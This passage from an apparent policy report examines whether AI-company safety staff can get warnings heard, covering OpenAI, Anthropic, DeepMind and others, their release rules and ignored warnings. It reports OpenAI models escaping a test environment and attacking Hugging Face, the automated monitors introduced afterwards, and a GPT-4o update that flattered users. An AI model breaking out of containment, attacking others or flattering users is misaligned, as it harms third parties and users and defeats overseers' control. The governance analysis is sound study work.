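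Ed David had more success with President Nixon because he addressed the political objection. Nixon's staff were considering cancelling the last two moon landings, Apollo 16 and 17. They worried that Nixon would lose votes if there were an accident on Apollo 17, which was due about a month before the 1972 election. David argued that the country had already paid for everything except the fuel, and suggested delaying Apollo 17 until December, after the election. Both missions went ahead.

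Lane's account of his own meetings suggests that frequency of contact reflects what the president needs at the time. He sometimes saw Clinton once a week and sometimes not for three weeks, depending on whether the president had a speech or interview coming up that involved science. Even at one meeting a week, he would have needed about ten months to match the 42 meetings that King had in six weeks. Clinton's old friends from the election campaign saw him far more often, and they were there to make his presidency succeed.

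After 1976, presidents had a reason to keep their science advisers at a distance even if they were interested in science, because Congress could call the advisers to testify. Congress had written the White House science office into law that year, after Nixon abolished its predecessor, and this made the office's director subject to questioning that other presidential assistants could avoid. Allan Bromley, who advised the first President Bush, suspected that the White House had kept him out of the inner circle for this reason. If he was right, the law that made the post more secure also reduced the adviser's access to the president. The law doesn't help separate the effect of access from the effect of a president's interest in science, because it applied to every director after 1976.

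### What the president's science council produced

Presidents also have a council of about 30 outside scientists, engineers and executives, which the science adviser chairs or co-chairs. In *Public advocates, private advisors*, Evans and Matthews (2024) traced the council's work using archives and interviews with 19 former members. Their figures allow a rough comparison of presidents.

| President | How often he met the council | Reports and letters it produced |
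|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | About once or twice a year | 7 |
| Bill Clinton | About once or twice a year | 23 |
| George W. Bush | About once or twice a year | 18 |
| Barack Obama | Often | 36 |
| Donald Trump (first term) | Never | 3 |

Obama's council met with him the most and produced the most reports. Trump's council never met with him and produced the fewest, but he appointed it so late that it had only about two years to work. Its three reports come to 1.5 a year, not very far below the 2.25 a year under George W. Bush, who did meet with his council. Obama's council also had more money than most, which paid for meetings every two months.

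More importantly, the table counts only the advice given. Obama's council made 440 recommendations, but that total does not show how many he accepted.

Evans and Matthews think that when the council did influence Obama, the close match between its work and his own interests probably helped. At their first meeting, he chose subjects from a list the council had prepared and gave priority to pandemics and vaccines. The council's 2009 report on swine flu, a subject on which Obama had asked for advice, later led to a new office for global health security within the NSC.

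Evans and Matthews credit two reports on less usual subjects with longer-lasting effects, which continued after Obama left office, when the council's meetings with him could no longer have helped. One report led regulators to let Americans buy hearing aids over the counter, and the other gave courts new scientific grounds for judging forensic evidence.

### Richard Clarke's request for a meeting

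The 9/11 Commission examined a case in which an adviser's access became more limited while his subject stayed the same. Richard Clarke coordinated counterterrorism policy on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. He sat with cabinet members when they discussed terrorism under Clinton, but under Bush his committee reported to the deputies of cabinet members.

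On 25 January 2001, five days after Bush took office, Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, and asked urgently for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda. The cabinet-level group first met on al-Qaeda on 4 September, a week before the 11 September attacks. It had met often before then on other matters, including Russia and the Middle East.

Clarke's warning went to the deputies and took more than seven months to reach the cabinet members. The deputies spent part of that time working on a broader strategy against al-Qaeda, which Rice wanted before the cabinet members met, so the delay is weaker evidence for direct access than it first appears.

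Clarke's experience under Clinton makes it less clear that advisers with more access are heeded more. In 1998, when better access got him into the discussion, he drew up a plan for a sustained campaign against al-Qaeda, but Clinton's cabinet members never formally adopted it.

Besides Clarke, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, was also warning Bush's White House. He briefed Bush in person most mornings, and the president's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 items related to Osama bin Laden between January and 10 September. Bush therefore heard about the danger regularly from someone with about as much access as an adviser can have. An earlier meeting might have produced a strategy sooner, but Clarke told the Commission that adopting his January proposals immediately would not have prevented the attacks.

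### Access for whole departments

Single cases cannot show how often access helps. The broadest evidence comes from Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), which examines why leaders start international crises that fail to get them what they want. Since the Second World War, states have fallen short of their aims in more than half of the crises they started.

Jost classified how 152 countries organised contact between their leaders and their diplomatic, defence and intelligence departments from 1946 to 2015. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reviews the book and describes the main types:

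- integrated, in which the departments take part in the leader's discussions and share information with each other;
- siloed, in which each department reports to the leader but they have no good way to check each other's information;
- fragmented, in which the leader shuts the departments out of the discussion.

Countries with integrated systems were significantly less likely than the others to start crises in which they failed to achieve their main aims. Siloed systems are the most relevant comparison here because their departments do have access to the leader, but that access was not enough without anyone to challenge the advice.

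In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved a military incursion into Indian-held Kashmir that led to the Kargil war with India. Pakistan's diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to accept the incursion, but Sharif had no reliable way to test the army's advice against theirs. He followed the army's advice, which left Pakistan worse off.

Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* also compares the same country at different times. For example, Mao Zedong consulted widely in 1962, when China feared an invasion from Taiwan, and judged the crisis fairly well. By the border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, he had shut out much of the bureaucracy, and he misjudged how the Soviets would react. Comparing Mao with himself rules out differences in personality between leaders as an explanation, though the Cultural Revolution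 had changed much else in China by 1969.

When President Johnson was making decisions on Vietnam, he sidelined the NSC in favour of informal "Tuesday Luncheons" with a few senior advisers, according to Mastro. These advisers saw the president regularly, and more often than most officials did, but the lunches replaced wider discussion. Jost argues that Johnson had poorer information when he escalated the war than earlier presidents had in other crises.

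Jost's main measure covers the rules for contact, not the number of meetings. His outcome measure is how a crisis turned out, so it does not show whether a leader acted on a particular warning. Leaders also choose their advisory systems themselves. Jost (2024) writes in *The United States during the Early Cold War* that Eisenhower and Kennedy kept integrated systems because they had little to fear from their officials. A leader who feels secure may consult more widely and also have less need to gamble on a foreign crisis.

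Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their country's type of system, most of them years after taking office. A leader's fixed personality is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But a change in circumstances, such as a growing fear of a coup, could still explain them if it made a leader both more isolated and more reckless.

Mastro also objects that Jost's cases tend to assume that officials had the right information and the leader only needed to hear it, but officials are often uncertain or wrong. Even when the information is accurate, leaders tend to fit it into what they already believe. Carter shows that they can accept the information and still reject what follows from it.

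### Beyond the leader's prior interest

The best evidence that advisers can change a leader's decision comes from the 2,685 American discussions. Jost and colleagues estimated how hawkish, or inclined to use force, each participant was. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views.

But this evidence concerns which advisers were present, not how often they saw the president. Presidents also choose whom to invite. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that leaders design their decision-making partly to control their advisers' influence. Presidents may invite more hawks because they are leaning towards war, and a measure of their general attitudes would not fully capture a change of mind about one crisis.

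On present evidence, the number of meetings mostly reflects how much a leader already cares about a subject. Having some access rather than none probably matters, as Holdren's example of the unsent memo suggests. It is much less clear that more meetings help an adviser who already sees the leader often, except when the facts are changing daily, as they were during foot-and-mouth.

As with banks, meetings scheduled well in advance would provide a fairer test, especially if officials recorded what happened to each warning. CISAC's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023) describes Schub's ongoing project to code what individual advisers recommended to American presidents and find out which of them got their way. Adding the number of times each adviser had seen the president beforehand would show whether those who got their way had seen him more often.

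## Where safety teams sit in AI companies

Safety teams in AI companies test new models for dangers, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Like a bank's risk officers, most safety staff can only advise the people who decide whether to release a model. Several companies publish rules about who may approve or stop a model, but the rules rarely cover how often safety staff meet those decision-makers.

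### OpenAI's changing teams

In 2023 OpenAI set up two teams to deal with severe risks. Superalignment worked on how to control future AI systems smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Preparedness assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. In the first version of its safety rules, OpenAI made Preparedness responsible for research, testing and forecasting, and had it report regularly to a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group.

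OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left, and moved the researchers into the wider research department. The company later closed two more teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

The Preparedness team lasted longer but lost two leaders. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised the job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year, as Rogelberg reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (2025). Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic, took the job in February 2026, about ten months after Candela left.

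The reporting line from the safety teams to Altman also became longer that year. The Information reported that in March he gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres. In July OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head.

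If Chen reports directly to Altman, as his title suggests, two people now stand between the head of safety and the chief executive. At the 70% pass rate in the bank example, about half of all warnings would be lost before reaching Altman. Glaese may well pass on more than 70% of them, because she was already head of alignment, according to Gizmodo, and so understands the warnings. But she is also now responsible for research, which a warning might delay.

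### The dispute over Preparedness

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the company had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain.

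In both accounts, senior staff work in separate teams that each handle one kind of risk. The accounts differ mainly on whether those people still make up a Preparedness team. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but moved to the narrower subject of self-improving AI. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement when Candela stepped down in 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had spread preparedness work over several teams and consolidated its governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

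Dividing the work affects some warnings more than others. An expert on biological weapons can judge a biological risk without a central team. But suppose a model is slightly below the danger levels for both hacking and improving itself, and the combination is worse than either alone. Nobody working on just one subject would have reason to raise it, so the warning would have to come from Jain or the advisory group. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired that group in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

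### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the decision as follows.

| Who | Members | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Staff appointed for one-year terms by the chief executive or his delegate | Assesses the risk and recommends what to do |
| Leadership | The chief executive or his delegate | Accepts any remaining risk and makes the final decision |
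| Safety and Security Committee | Some of the company's directors | Reviews decisions and demands reports |
| Board | All the directors | Reverses a decision or orders a different course |

The advisory group has no authority to stop a launch. It also cannot delay one by withholding its advice, which OpenAI calls a "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it. Its members need the chief executive to reappoint them each year, so they have the same reason to soften a warning as a CRO who wants to keep being invited back.

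It is harder to tell who above the chief executive can stop a release. In a statement on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the Safety and Security Committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The framework that followed two months later gives the board the power to reverse a decision. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reports that Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, described its power as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A request is weaker than an order, though a chief executive would find it awkward to refuse one from four of his directors. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release.

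OpenAI's safety committee has become more independent since the company created it. Altman led it at first, as Morris reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (2024). Altman had dissolved the Superalignment team only weeks earlier. He left the committee in September 2024, when Kolter became chair.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's role part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure its business. The agreements also require safety decisions to come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the business. He has no seat or vote on the business's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments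 could matter a great deal or be "just the words on paper".

The committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. The framework gives Jain no secondary reporting line to the committee and no right to meet it without executives present, both of which the Basel Committee asks banks to give their CROs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it complies with new laws, provides for the committee to receive important changes to the framework, but does not require that it also receive a safety team's objection to a launch.

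Some staff reach directors outside formal reporting lines. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, that Balesni had been discussing limits on AI models that are hard to monitor with board members and top executives. An organisation chart would not have shown this contact, and the published rules did not protect it.

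OpenAI introduced a different kind of authority to stop work in August 2026, after some of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes automated monitors that alert the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detection, so if it meets both targets, a dangerous run should last no more than about an hour after detection.

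Under this rule, work stops unless staff can show that it is safe, so nobody has to persuade Altman. A similar rule might have helped at Credit Suisse, where the warning about Archegos stalled in a committee. But OpenAI's rule applies only to dangers that software can detect within minutes. A researcher who thinks a finished model is too risky to release still has to go through Glaese and Chen, or write to the advisory group.

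### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the others

Anthropic gives one member of staff more formal power than OpenAI does. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. Under the 2025 version of the policy, Kaplan worked directly with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of the decision. Staff could report breaches of the policy to Kaplan anonymously, and the company promised a way to take complaints about him to a board member.

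The trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect a majority of its directors. Directors chosen this way have less reason than most to put a profitable launch ahead of a warning. The trust's influence is slow, though, because it acts by choosing directors rather than vetoing particular models. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the policy, dropping an earlier promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. That leaves more to the judgement of Amodei and Kaplan.

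Kaplan also has a leading role in Anthropic's science, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, has not separated safety from research at the top. But he is much closer to the chief executive than Jain is, and he shares the decision instead of advising on it.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's principles, and its AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. Under the company's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, when tests show a model approaching a dangerous level of ability, the company draws up a plan, which bodies such as these councils review and approve. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and hardly needs a reporting line to raise concerns with him. But Google owns DeepMind and uses its models in Google products, so a warning that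 would delay a product may have to reach Google's executives as well. The framework has no rule for what happens if those executives disagree with a council.

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review OpenAI's most capable models before Microsoft released them widely. The safety board can stop a release only if Microsoft needs its approval to launch. For Microsoft's wider programme, its 2025 Frontier Governance Framework leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. A committee of Microsoft's board of directors oversees its responsible AI policies, along with environmental and social matters.

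Meta and xAI have published less about who decides. In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta committed to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk and could not be made safer. A leadership team approves releases after reviewers assess the remaining risk, but the framework does not name the team's members or a head of safety. Appealing to the board over that team would have limited effect, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholders' votes. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, promised in its 2025 risk framework to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, but did not name them.

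### Inside research or outside it

Chen argues that putting OpenAI's safety staff inside research will give them "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster than before and releasing them at shorter intervals. A safety team that sees a model only in the last weeks before launch therefore has less time to find problems and get them fixed.

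Several outside AI safety experts made a similar case in 2024, when OpenAI folded Superalignment into research. They told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake, partly because separation can set safety staff and other researchers against each other. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them.

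Critics reply that a safety team inside the research department has less independence, and so less power to delay or block a launch. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (2026), a commentator's newsletter, argues that this reporting structure matters more than how many safety leaders have left OpenAI. Shorter release cycles strengthen the critics' case, because a research chief with a tighter schedule has more to lose from each delay. The same disagreement arises over whether security chiefs should be moved out of the technology department.

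Chen and his critics are partly talking about different warnings. Suppose that 100 problems arise in a year's work on new models. Eighty are easy to fix if someone raises them early. The other 20 can be fixed only by delaying a launch, and each would do ten times as much harm as one of the 80.

| | Cheap fixes made (of 80) | Launches delayed (of 20) | Warnings acted on | Units of harm prevented |
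|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff inside research | 60 | 2 | 62 | 80 |
| Separate safety staff | 30 | 10 | 40 | 130 |

The integrated company acts on 50% more warnings but prevents much less harm. If the problems that require a delay were only twice as harmful as the rest, the integrated company would prevent more, by 64 to 50. These numbers are invented, but they show why a count of warnings acted on would not settle the argument, even if OpenAI published one.

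Counting the arguments just before launches would not show whether Chen or the critics are right either. Such arguments will become rarer if Chen is right, because staff will have already fixed the problems, but also if the critics are right, because staff will have stopped asking for delays that their own managers would refuse.

Deciding between Chen's argument and the critics' would require knowing when staff raised each concern, how much it would have cost to act on it, and what the company changed. If Chen is right, safety staff will raise more concerns during training after July 2026, and more of those concerns will change a model's design. If the critics are right, companies will grant requests to delay a launch less often, or staff will stop making them, with the biggest drop where a delay would cost most.

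OpenAI already has some of these records. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it documents the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives and the reasons for the group's decisions. It could publish how often leadership rejected the group's recommendations without revealing anything about its models. But OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so a low rejection rate might only mean that the group rarely proposes delays.

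The main evidence so far since the reorganisation is that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) called it the first time the company had paused development over safety. It is hard to infer from this how OpenAI would treat an ordinary objection to an ordinary launch, because the pause followed an embarrassing attack on another company and, as The Next Web noted, OpenAI had not revealed who made the decision. The pause therefore counts less against the critics than it first seems to, even though safety staff had just moved under the research chief.

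The Next Web's proposed test is whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. That would be a better test of the company's openness than of its safety staff's influence, because OpenAI could announce every pause and still turn down most requests for one.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in specifying who should be responsible for risk. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on governance.

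Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring severe risks, and for checking that the whole process works. The code describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough:

- a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company handles risk;
- the executives who run research and product development manage the risks that their own work creates;
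- an executive who runs neither of these supports and monitors them;
- an internal or external auditor, or someone similar, checks the process.

This arrangement accommodates both sides of the argument over integration. Chen can have safety staff inside research, where they help to manage the risk, as long as an executive outside research monitors the risk. Glaese could not be that executive because her job covers research as well as safety.

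OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not make clear whether the company has given the monitoring job to someone else. Its section on responsibility for managing risk names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for Europe, but no individual executive. The directors of the Irish company oversee severe risks for EU purposes. They may be able to keep a model out of Europe, but they probably could not stop the parent company from training it in the United States.

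The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers of the most capable models that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure they follow the framework. The law does not require a head of safety, a board committee or any particular reporting line.

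SB 53 is stronger on internal reports. It forbids companies to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the gravest risks who tell the authorities, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe this. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

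This gives safety staff something close to a second reporting line to the board, scheduled in advance, which their managers cannot cancel. But it carries only reports of serious danger or breaches of the law, so a researcher who thinks a launch should wait three weeks for more testing would probably not use it.

Under the EU code, by contrast, protecting people who report risks is one of several signs of a healthy risk culture. The signs include reminding staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

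Neither set of rules requires a company to tell the public who its head of safety reports to, how often that person meets the chief executive or the board, or how many of the safety team's recommendations its leaders rejected. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. OpenAI can therefore comply with both sets of rules without saying publicly whether Kolter's committee has ever delayed a model.

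## What happened to safety warnings inside AI companies

AI companies don't have to publish what their safety staff recommended, so outsiders learn about individual warnings mainly from resignations, leaked emails and the reports companies write after an accident. These sources provide evidence of seven cases in which leaders rejected a safety warning, heard it too late or may never have heard it. All seven involve OpenAI, although Microsoft made the decision in the first.

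| Case | Who warned | People in between | Did it arrive? | What leaders decided | What the company says |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | An employee, afterwards | None | Too late | Microsoft ran the test without the joint safety board's approval | Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it |
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | The team's two heads | Few or none | Yes | The team did not get what OpenAI had promised | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do |
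| Memo on weak security, 2023–24 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher | None | Yes | OpenAI reprimanded him and later dismissed him | His concerns did not lead to his dismissal |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers | Not stated | Yes | Release the update | This was the wrong call |
| Account of a future attacker, June 2025 | Staff who reviewed the account | Unclear | Yes | Ban the account but not tell the police | The case did not meet its threshold for telling them |
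| Monitoring of models under test, before July 2026 | Two employees | None | Yes | Continue testing without extra safeguards | It is committed to safety |
| Models leaving their test environment, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Let the test run | Earlier signals could have prevented the later attack |

### Emails to the top

The clearest refusal to act on a warning came some months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the passage in which the employees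 say that no extra security measures followed.

These employees warned the executives directly. The executives evidently read the warning, since they answered it, but they rejected it because of the launch schedule. The evidence is better than usual because the journalists saw the messages and didn't have to rely on anyone's memory.

OpenAI has said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. But in October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas complained that the company had left the two employees' warnings out of its reply to Casar's earlier letter about the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that on the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI described a replay of the incident in which its new automated monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. That figure probably overstates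 how well the monitors would have done in the real attack, because engineers who already know what an attack looked like can tune a monitor to catch it. But even a fraction of that time would have been enough to stop a test, which suggests that the two employees were asking for something useful.

It also matters which executives received the emails. OpenAI employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved (凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times article). Counting the layers between safety staff and the chief executive would therefore not have measured how close the staff were to the people making many of those decisions.

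OpenAI had another chance to act in late May. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company saw models leaving their test environment and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A better reporting line might have helped if an engineer noticed a sign but had no power to halt the test.

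Some refusals have nothing to do with a launch schedule. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI staff had discussed a ChatGPT user in June 2025, after the user described scenes of gun violence, and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The ban counts as acting on the warning, but contacting the police might have mattered more.

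No product depended on that decision. OpenAI had a threshold for going to the police, partly because reporting users on weak evidence can also do harm, and its leaders judged that this case fell below it. Giving the reviewers a more direct line to Altman would have helped only if he had been willing to lower the threshold. The danger in one account is also much easier to see after an attack than before it, when reviewers see many disturbing conversations that are not followed by violence.

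### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. In its own account, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It decided to launch the update anyway because it had scored well on the company's standard tests and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

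A more senior tester might have got the same answer, because OpenAI had considered the objection and found it too vague. The company had no test for flattery at that stage of its process, so the testers had no analysis of their own to counter the favourable figures. NASA's safety staff were in the same position during Columbia's last flight.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and trial users were happy. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery and announce even small changes to its models.

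Blocking a launch whenever testers are uneasy would delay some sound updates. Suppose OpenAI prepares 50 updates in a year, and five have a serious fault that its measurements miss. The testers sense something wrong with four of those five, but also with six of the 45 sound ones. If OpenAI goes by its measurements, it releases all five faulty updates. If it blocks whatever makes the testers uneasy, it releases one faulty update and needlessly delays six sound ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile if a faulty release does more than one and a half times as much harm as a needless delay. That seems likely for a product with hundreds of millions of users, though less so if each delay lasts months.

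Under the new rules, OpenAI's leaders still decide whether a problem is bad enough to block a launch, so testers have no veto. The rules concern how a model behaves when it is about to be released. The two employees who emailed executives were worried about how OpenAI monitored its models during testing, so the lesson of GPT-4o did not clearly apply to their concern.

### Boards that could have said no

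Stop authority can also fail when a company skips the approval step, as Microsoft did in India in 2022. It tested a version of its Bing search engine there that used an early form of GPT-4, without first getting approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the lapse to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it after investigating. One of OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the test from an employee who stopped him after a board meeting, rather than through formal channels.

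The joint board never had to consider a warning, because nobody asked for its approval. A veto like this works only if a launch is technically impossible without the board's approval, or if people expect consequences for skipping that step.

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and they used it against Altman in November 2023. According to Lawfare, they said they could not trust him to share safety-relevant information candidly. He returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, and the board's safety-focused members lost their seats. Any safety researcher thinking of taking a complaint over Altman's head would have noticed that outcome. The dispute was about candour in general, so it does not show how the board would have handled a particular warning. But it is a good example of Aghion and Tirole's distinction, since the directors had the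 formal authority to remove the chief executive while he had the real authority.

### Researchers who resigned

Few safety leaders have been better placed than Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist and sat on its board until November 2023. Yet the Superalignment team he led with Jan Leike never received the computing power it had been promised, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete. Both men left in May 2024. Leike announced his resignation, Fortune (2024) reported, and then wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed the company had a lot more to do.

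A request for computing power is only loosely a warning, and OpenAI could argue about what it owed, since the promise covered four years and the company dissolved the team after less than one. Sutskever had also voted to dismiss Altman, so the team may have lost much of its influence even though its place on the organisation chart stayed the same.

Other researchers complained more about limits on what they could tell the public than about executives ignoring them. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that he objected to growing limits on what he could publish and thought people dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on risks, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a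 growing say in what was appropriate to publish (Fortune (2024)). If he is right, staff whose warnings executives have rejected may also struggle to publish them, because people whose job is to protect the company's reputation review them first.

A resignation avoids that review. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and posted a letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). The letter brought three senators who had disagreed about AI behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Other lawmakers called for new rules on AI (Reuters,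 *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026).

Coxon's letter reached more decision-makers than most internal memos could. But it concerned the whole industry, and there is no report that Anthropic had refused a particular warning from him, so the case doesn't belong in the table. Resigning is also something a person can do only once, and it removes someone who might have noticed the next problem.

### Dismissals before October 2026

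Aschenbrenner's case is the most troubling for supporters of a direct line to the board, because he took his concerns to directors himself. He says he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign governments were far too weak, and shared it with a couple of directors after a serious security incident. By his account, the HR department gave him a formal warning for going to the board, and the company later told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

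OpenAI's official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report that the company dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly sharing confidential information. Aschenbrenner says the document was a set of safety ideas he had shown to outside researchers for comment.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its decision to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*).

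In both cases the company gave a reason unrelated to the warning, and outsiders can't tell whether it was the real reason. Large companies often dismiss people for leaks and misconduct, and some of those people will also have raised objections. But staff deciding whether to speak up don't know the real reason either.

### The three researchers

The dispute over Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is better documented, because both sides have given accounts. OpenAI dismissed the three around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had invited METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, to examine the attack.

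OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It also said the violations went beyond the work with outside evaluators, and a research leader wrote to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR (2026), *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research.

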